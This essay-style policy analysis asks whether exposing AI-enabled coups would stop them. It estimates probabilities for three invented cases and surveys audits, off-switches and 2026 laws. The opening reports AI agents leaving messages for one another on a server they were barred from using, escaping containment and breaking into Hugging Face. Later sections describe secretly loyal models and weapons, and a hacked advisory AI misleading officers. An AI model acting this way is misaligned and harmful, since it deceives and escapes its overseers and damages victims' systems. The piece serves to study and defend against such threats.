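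Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, on a server they were not meant to use for messages. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the server failed in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know what the internal team had seen.

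A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests that day. The company connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. So OpenAI had the evidence for about eight weeks before it reached people who understood it and could act, and the announcement came two days after that.

| What happened | Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's announcement |
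|---|---|---|
| OpenAI says it will delay its next model, Astra | 7 August | 17 |
| OpenAI announces a partial pause in training | 18 August | 28 |
| OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 26 August | 36 |
| OpenAI releases Astra | 3 September | 44 |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 118 |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and published a 23-page account by the end of the month. Fortune (2026) reported this while OpenAI was still promising to share more of its own side of the story. Hugging Face, as the victim, could tell the public a good deal without OpenAI's permission, but it could not explain why the agents had broken in.

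The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, while smaller ones went ahead. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that work on products continued and that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the attack. OpenAI had separately concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it is hard to say how much of the pause was due to exposure and how much to a danger OpenAI found itself.

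No government ordered any of it. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration about delaying Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 10 August, some members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). That same month, 15 states jointly called for more transparency (City & State PA, 2026). A press release about their demand, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General), says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which the company had in fact kept for internal use. This small error suggests how easily officials could misread evidence of a secret loyalty, which would be much harder to interpret.

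The outside investigation was quick. METR, the evaluator that later assessed Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their findings 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. But Greenblatt explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated itself. These terms were useful for a hacking incident, but if an executive suspected of treason could set similar limits, he could keep auditors away from his own conduct.

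State investigators seem to have fared worse, despite their legal powers. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). If the state is right, its lawyers still lacked the full record 118 days after the announcement, and the court case was only beginning.

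These times don't predict how people would respond to a coup. Officials treated the attack as a serious failure rather than an emergency, and they might send police to a company that was plotting against the state. But OpenAI announced its own involvement, stopped the tests and invited investigators in, which a plotter would not do. The gap between insiders and outsiders would probably matter either way. The people who controlled the agents could stop them within a day or two of understanding what was happening, while outsiders needed weeks to get a partial account, and in a power grab the people in control would be the ones accused.

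OpenAI has since tried to make its response much faster. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The two steps together allow an hour, about as long as South Korea's lawmakers had between the soldiers' arrival and the vote. But staff follow this rule at the company's request, and a chief executive might be able to overrule or replace them.

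### Two public resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), while a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million.

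Hardly anyone tried to discredit Coxon. He had given up his equity to leave (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), so his critics could not easily say he was after money. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said he mostly agreed with Coxon, though under the plan he then published the company would keep building.

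The day Coxon resigned, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not. In Kastner's scenario, the government keeps using the corrupted AI for the same reason. Three weeks after Coxon resigned, several companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left the company soon afterwards. On 3 October he published an essay arguing that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A week later Robinson told National Public Radio that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

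Coxon's post must have come close to creating common knowledge, since anyone could see how many others had read it. But he had not revealed a crime that a prosecutor could charge, and even readers who believed every word had no obvious next step. The midterm elections two months later gave them a way to act. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) reported that the midterms favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, though it is hard to know how many votes the issue decided.

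The resignations were warnings about danger, so we can't infer from them how the public would respond to proof of a plot. But they show that a technical insider can reach a huge audience in days, even without documents, and that the companies can keep working while most of that audience is still deciding what to ask for.

### What the accused can say and do

People accused of wrongdoing usually start by denying it, because denial is quick and easy. Elizabeth Holmes denied the story about Theranos on television the same evening, and Erdoğan called the recording of him and his son a fake. AI makes such denials more believable because convincing fakes exist. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested such denials on more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of politicians' scandals. Falsely calling a report misinformation helped politicians keep support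 when the report was written, but not when it was on video. The experiments were done before AI could make convincing video, so such denials probably work better against video evidence now.

When denial fails, the accused can attack the accuser's motives. He can say that rivals want his market, that a dismissed engineer wants revenge, or that a foreign government wants his technology. Such charges work best when they are partly true, as with the envious executives in Kastner's scenario and the Gülen movement in Turkey. Coxon gave up his equity, which protected him from one such charge, but most witnesses to a plot would have taken part in its early stages and would have to explain their own involvement.

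The head of an AI company can also use its chatbot to try to win over the public. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. Training a model to persuade made it up to about 50% more persuasive, and models trained this way tended to be less accurate. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbots and had no particular reason to distrust them. People who read that a chatbot's maker is plotting a coup might refuse to discuss it with the chatbot, though those who get their news from the chatbot might never learn of the story.

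The accused may instead agree that the problem is serious and promise to fix it. He appoints an inquiry, sets its terms and asks everyone to wait for the findings. An honest company would do much the same, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone whether he is honest. They can check whether he gives up control of anything in the meantime. If he keeps the same access to the AI throughout the inquiry, the plot can go on while R grows.

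He may also remove the people who could act, as the Turkish and Malaysian governments did with police and prosecutors. A president can dismiss a prosecutor, though a company head can't. Either can cancel an engineer's access in seconds, and she may then be unable to prove what she saw.

### Whether exposure brings the seizure forward

The most dangerous way for accused plotters to respond is to act sooner. In Egypt in July 1952, officers plotting against the king learned that the government had some of their names, so they launched their coup about two weeks early and took Cairo overnight. The Turkish plotters of 2016 had planned to start at about 3 a.m., but the intelligence service heard of the plot the afternoon before, so they began about five hours early, when the streets were still full of people who could resist. In Chile in June 1973, the government uncovered a plot and was about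 to remove a colonel from his command. He led his tanks to the presidential palace anyway, and loyal troops defeated him within hours.

Acting early usually hurts plotters, because they would have chosen the earlier date themselves if it had been better for them. Suppose a plotter has a 40% chance of success today and would have an 80% chance once he finished preparing. After a leak, he expects a 60% chance of arrest if he waits, so waiting would give him only a 32% chance of success (40% × 80%). He therefore acts at once with a 40% chance, half of what he would have had without the leak.

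That reasoning assumes that he would certainly have gone ahead. The executive in Kastner's scenario makes his AI loyal first and puts off deciding whether to use it. Suppose only 30% of people who prepare this way would ever attempt a seizure, again with an 80% chance of success. Without exposure, 24% of them would take power. If exposure frightened all of them into trying immediately, with a 40% chance of success, 40% would take power. Exposure would reduce the number of takeovers only if more than two in five gave up instead.

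Whether plotters give up depends partly on what will happen to them if they do. A plotter who expects prison either way has little reason to stop, like the president facing a scandal in the earlier example. One who has so far done nothing worse than ask an engineer for improper access may be relieved to abandon the plan. This is another advantage of exposing a plot early, although that is also when there is least proof.

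An accuser can reduce the risk that exposure will make the plotter act sooner by first telling people who can cut off the plotter's access, then telling the public an hour later. This works only if those people are trustworthy and act quickly. If one of them is in the plot, the plotter will be warned while the public still knows nothing.

However, the prospect of exposure can deter people who have not yet started. Suppose a would-be plotter expects an 80% chance of success if he stays hidden but only 20% if someone exposes him in time. If he puts the chance of timely exposure at 10%, his overall chance of success is 74%. If he puts it at 50%, his overall chance of success falls to 50%. A plotter who needs at least a 60% chance of success to justify the risk would go ahead in the first case but not in the second.

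This benefit probably outweighs the danger of haste while plotters still need many people, since any of them might talk and the others could still act on what they heard. The benefit shrinks as AI takes over those people's work. A plotter who expects exposure will also look for schemes that are less likely to leak, with fewer human helpers and shorter preparations, and better AI makes such schemes easier to find. He will not fear exposure much if he thinks investigators will need five weeks for a partial report and prosecutors four months to reach court.

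## Judging three cases, and what would make exposure count

A rough way to judge whether a plotter should fear exposure is to multiply four chances: that people believe the evidence, that someone still has the means to stop the scheme, that those people act together, and that they finish before the point of no return. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, the last is the chance that people finish in time, given that they believe the evidence, have the means and have agreed to use them.

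The three cases are invented and their numbers are illustrative. The precedents suggest which numbers should be high and which low, but nobody has measured any of them.

| | Case A: company head, still planning | Case B: head of state, automated civil service | Case C: deployed weapons, secretly loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the evidence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Someone has the means | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
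| They act together | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They act in time | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a halt | 52% | 14% | Under 1% |

### Case A: a company head who is still planning

The head of a leading AI company has told two engineers to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and his message has leaked. The company still has a human workforce, and no army uses its models.

A written order is much easier to understand than a technical finding, so belief gets 0.8. The score isn't higher because he can call the message a fake or a joke, and no audit can confirm a loyalty that nobody has trained into the AI yet.

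He needs engineers, landlords, investors and government permission, and a few police officers could arrest him. That justifies 0.9 for means. It isn't 1 because he may have the president on his side, or may already have a hacking system strong enough to protect him.

Acting together gets 0.8 because few people would need to act. A prosecutor or a data-centre landlord could do a lot alone, and a government could order others to help. But each of them might wait for someone else to take on one of the world's most valuable companies, and the staff might defend a chief executive they like, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

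He also still has to train the model and sell it to an army, which must then deploy it. California took almost four months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a plot at this stage would probably leave that much time, so acting in time gets 0.9.

The product is about 52%, lower than many people would expect from four inputs that all look good. The plot could also fail because the engineers refuse or the training doesn't work, so 52% isn't its overall chance of failure.

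### Case B: a head of state with an automated civil service

A president has replaced most civil servants with AI systems that follow presidential directives. Soldiers and police are still human. A leaked plan shows that he intends to cancel an election he expects to lose.

Belief again gets 0.8, because the plan names dates and officials, and people can soon check whether he is following it. Some of his supporters will reject it, but officers, judges and legislators matter most here.

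The means of stopping him are much weaker. Officials who ignored Wolfgang Kapp's orders in 1920 did a lot to defeat him, but this president has already dismissed the officials who could do the same. Soldiers could still refuse to help him. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes American military personnel as very strongly opposed to breaking the law, loyal to the Constitution, and confident that their colleagues feel the same. A president would find it hard to get their active help, but he may not need it if his AI systems can cancel the election and freeze his opponents' bank accounts while the army stays in its barracks. An even chance that exposure would stop him seems reasonable.

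Officers who resist have to disobey their lawful superior, and a government with AI can watch them closely, so acting together also scores 0.5. Acting in time scores 0.7, because the election date gives some warning but an automated ministry could dismiss a hundred officers in an afternoon.

The result, 14%, can at least be compared with history. According to Chin and Wright's count, fewer than one in five self-coups by elected leaders have failed. Those leaders had human civil servants, which suggests 14% is too high. But they chose when to act, whereas this president's plan became public before he was ready, which suggests 14% is too low.

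### Case C: weapons that are already loyal

An army has replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous weapons, and an executive at the company that supplied them has made the weapons secretly loyal to him. An outside auditor finds signs of this and publishes them.

A single audit is easy to doubt, and the generals who bought the weapons would have to admit a terrible mistake, so belief scores only 0.5.

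Means gets only 0.1 because the weapons probably give the executive decisive capability. The 0.1 is the chance that enough force lies outside his control, or that someone can disable the weapons in a way he can't block.

Soldiers are used to following orders, so one trusted general could coordinate them quickly. But they may rely on the same AI for advice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the system that most officers consult, and it tells all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Acting together therefore gets 0.5.

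The estimated chance of acting in time is 0.3, because the executive can order the weapons to move within minutes of reading the auditor's report. Multiplying the estimates gives 0.75%.

### Which input matters most

The inputs are multiplied together, so halving any of them halves the result. Some have more room to rise than others. The table shows what the result would be if one input rose to 100% and the others stayed the same.

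| Input raised to 1 | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 14% | 0.75% |
| People believe the evidence | 65% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Someone has the means | 58% | 28% | 7.5% |
| They act together | 65% | 28% | 1.5% |
| They act in time | 58% | 20% | 2.5% |

Better evidence and better coordination would help most against the company head. People are already fairly likely to believe the evidence against the president, and his opponents mainly need more ways to stop him and more confidence in one another. Hardly anything would help in the weapons case except giving people a way to stop the power grab. Even if they were certain to believe the auditor, act together and act in time, exposure would have only a 10% chance of working.

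Another test starts with the company head's case and changes one input at a time to its value in the weapons case. Using the lower figure for either belief or acting together alone reduces the chance of a halt from 52% to 32%. The lower figure for time reduces it to 17%, and the lower figure for means reduces it to 6%. So most of the difference between the two cases comes from whether anyone can still stop the plotter.

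### How the arithmetic can mislead

The factors are linked, and ignoring this can make the answer too high or too low. Suppose that half of all presidents like the one in Case B face an independent-minded army and half face an obedient one. Only the independent-minded armies have the means to stop him, and 80% of them would act together, compared with 20% of obedient armies. Someone who averages over all armies gets 50% for acting together, and 14% overall. But the calculation has already excluded obedient armies by that step, so the right figure is 80%, which raises the answer to 22%.

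The link between proof and time has the opposite effect. Suppose exposure is equally likely to come early or late. Early on, people have a 40% chance of believing it and a 90% chance of acting in time. Later, the chances are 95% and 20%. Multiplying the average chances gives 37%, but the chance that people both believe it and act in time is 27.5%.

Small errors in the inputs also build up. The answer for the president is 14%, but it should be 7% if every input is 0.1 too high, or 26% if every input is 0.1 too low.

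A long chain of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives one stage is often stronger in the next, and giving even chances at every stage ignores this. A chain may also leave out other routes to the same result. An exposed company head might lose his nerve, or a partner might betray him, without anyone having to act together.

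For these reasons the method is better for comparing cases than for giving odds. It can't meaningfully separate 14% from 20%, but its comparison of the company head with the weapons is more robust. If every input for the company head is 0.1 too high and every input for the weapons is 0.1 too low, exposure still has a 31% chance of working against him, compared with 3% against the weapons.

### Measures that would raise the chances

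Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies disclose what their strongest models can do, including models they use only internally, since those models may help build the next ones. They also want companies to reveal who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power. An executive who takes over a tenth of the company's computers for a project nobody can explain would then attract questions early. Where publication would be dangerous, the details should still go to groups such as many employees, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. These disclosures would mainly make people more likely to believe the evidence and act in time.

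They also suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. That could save weeks, though a plotter who controlled a model's training would presumably remove the feature first.

Outside auditors with deep access would make the evidence more believable. Forethought wants them to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally also the code that produced both and the record of changes to that code. Companies could also take a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as they finish training it and store copies in several safe places. If anyone altered the model afterwards, the fingerprint would no longer match. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that someone trained into the model earlier, but investigators could use it to work out which period to examine, which would help them find the culprit.

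If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, an internal team can do the deepest checks instead. This is a reasonable safeguard against a rogue employee but a poor one against the head of the company, who can dismiss the team.

For armies, the most important measures concern the means. An army that uses several AI suppliers is harder to capture through any one of them. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of its weapons and one supplier is corrupt. The other two-thirds of the weapons could defeat the disloyal third, but only if someone can order them to fight before it wins. Most of this benefit also disappears if all three suppliers used the same AI to design their weapons, because the weapons might then share a hidden loyalty or a security flaw. Forethought's rule therefore covers the AI that develops the weapons as well as the companies that sell them.

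Divided command would stop any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or need the approval of several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. This is the measure that most directly limits a president. Generals will worry that extra approvals would cause delays in a war, but an army could reduce that problem by requiring them only for operations inside the country.

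Vetoes help before a system is in use. Once weapons are in the field, opponents need an off-switch that the plotter doesn't hold and the weapons can't disable. But an enemy might use the switch too. Suppose three bodies each hold a key, and each has a 70% chance of being able and willing to use it in a real coup and a 5% chance of being tricked into using it at the wrong moment. If any one key is enough, the switch works 97% of the time in a coup, but there is a 14% chance of a disastrous mistake. If all three are needed, a mistake is very unlikely, but the switch works only 34% of the time. If two are needed, it works 78% of the time, with a 0.7% chance of a mistake. These figures assume that the three bodies act independently, so it would be unwise to give all the keys to presidential appointees.

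Finally, sharing access to strong systems would let auditors and opponents use AI as good as the plotter's. Forethought recommends sharing political and strategic advice widely, including with all parties, but giving AI research capabilities to a company's employees and auditors. It recommends that several government bodies oversee military capabilities without spreading them further. However, each additional user gives terrorists or foreign spies another person from whom they might steal the system.

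Together these measures could make a large difference even in Case C. Suppose audits raise the chance of belief from 0.5 to 0.8, several suppliers and a well-designed off-switch raise the chance of having the means to act from 0.1 to 0.5, and faster alerts raise the chance of acting in time from 0.3 to 0.5. The chance of a halt would then rise from under 1% to 10%. That is still low, so the same audits would be far more valuable before deployment, when the army could simply cancel its order.

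### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

Forethought accepts that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove many of these measures first, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway.

Some safeguards are hard for one actor to remove alone, but they protect less than they seem to. Other powerful people would lose something if disclosure ended, so they might resist. A government also can't rewrite the terms on which a company sells it AI, but it can switch suppliers. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

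Safeguards that cause little disruption are also harder to attack. A leader can easily cancel an audit that delays every new model by three months, because many people will be glad it's gone, but he needs a better excuse to cancel one that takes a weekend.

Forethought's most convincing reply is that many potential plotters are opportunists. They would never work for years to take over a country, but might do it if they found themselves with sole control of a powerful system and nobody watching. A safeguard can stop an opportunist even if a determined plotter could remove it. And if people see a leader remove safeguards, by dismissing the auditors or taking over the off-switch, they have a reason to investigate before he is ready to seize power.

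The paper also raises the hope of a broad agreement made while nobody knows who will be able to seize power, since almost everyone would then want protection from everyone else. That argument gets weaker every year. By December 2026, the leading companies and governments can already guess that they will be among the few who could seize it.

### What exists in December 2026

The main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

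*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, but the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

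Audits could make people more likely to believe evidence of a plot. But none of the five commitments mentions secret loyalties or specifies how much the auditors may see. Two weeks before the signing, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others told the Senate that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

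A June executive order provides for voluntary government review of new models before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the review from 90 days to 30. The order also encourages access for certain operators of critical infrastructure, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). This modest form of shared access could help defenders find security flaws before a plotter exploited them. But early access would not cover a model that a company never intends to release.

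Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which is law: the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

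The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make exposure effective. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they are used, even internally, which would help outsiders judge an accusation. A federal testing centre could require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues see this requirement mainly as a way to limit how fast AI improves itself, but it would also preserve the human staff who can refuse to help a plotter, and so protect the means in Case A.

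*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes planned legislation that would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" and civil penalties. The emergency authority would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. AI is improving so fast that a plotter might finish a power grab before then.

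The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by two members of Congress, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that this power would apply in certain emergencies. In Case A, the plotter's own company would control the switch, so he could delay or refuse. The order would still be useful because it would give grid operators and landlords the legal backing they need to cut him off.

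In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack after 36 days, so a similar investigation could finish during that wait, before a corrupted model could pass its loyalty on. A secret loyalty might take longer to find.

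Some disclosure duties are already law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days. They must also send the agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are valuable because they cover unreleased models. But the law defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and property damage, so a quiet plot to seize power might not count.

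European Union law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The law does not cover systems that are solely for military use, such as the weapons in Case C.

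| Measure | Status | What it could improve | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Belief | Companies and the auditors they hire |
| June executive order | Voluntary | Belief, means | Federal agencies and some infrastructure operators |
| MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed | Belief, means | Mainly the Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Means, time | Secretary of Homeland Security |
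| Amodei's proposals | Proposed | Belief, means, time | Government and outside testers |
| California's disclosure law | In force | Belief, time | State agency and attorney general |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | In force | Belief, means | European Commission |

### If the culprit is the head of state

Most of the American powers in the table would belong to people who work for the president. He can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that agreed the audit dates. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), on a June memorandum about AI in national security, describes a military chain of command that runs from the people through their elected president to the soldier. That is the normal constitutional arrangement, but it would put a disloyal president at the top. Davidson points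 out that under current law it might even be legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

A power to block dangerous AI could therefore make exposure more effective against a company head and less effective against a president. The president could declare a rival company's models dangerous when his opponents needed them to audit his own models. If that lowered the means in Case B from 0.5 to 0.4, the chance of a halt would fall from 14% to about 11%.

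The president does not control California or the European Union. California can demand documents and sue, and the EU can close its market to a company that helps him, but neither can command the American army. Congress could do more, especially if Democrats take control in January and issue many more subpoenas, as Hashim and colleagues expect. But the president can veto its bills, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

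Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring the Commerce Secretary to send Congress the evidence behind every order to block a model, giving courts a quick way to reverse such orders, and giving one of the off-switch keys to someone the president can't dismiss. Forethought also wants the legislature to have its own technical experts, so that it doesn't have to rely on the president's. But in Case B, AI systems run the ministries, and those systems would carry out a court's ruling only if someone had trained them to put the law above the president.
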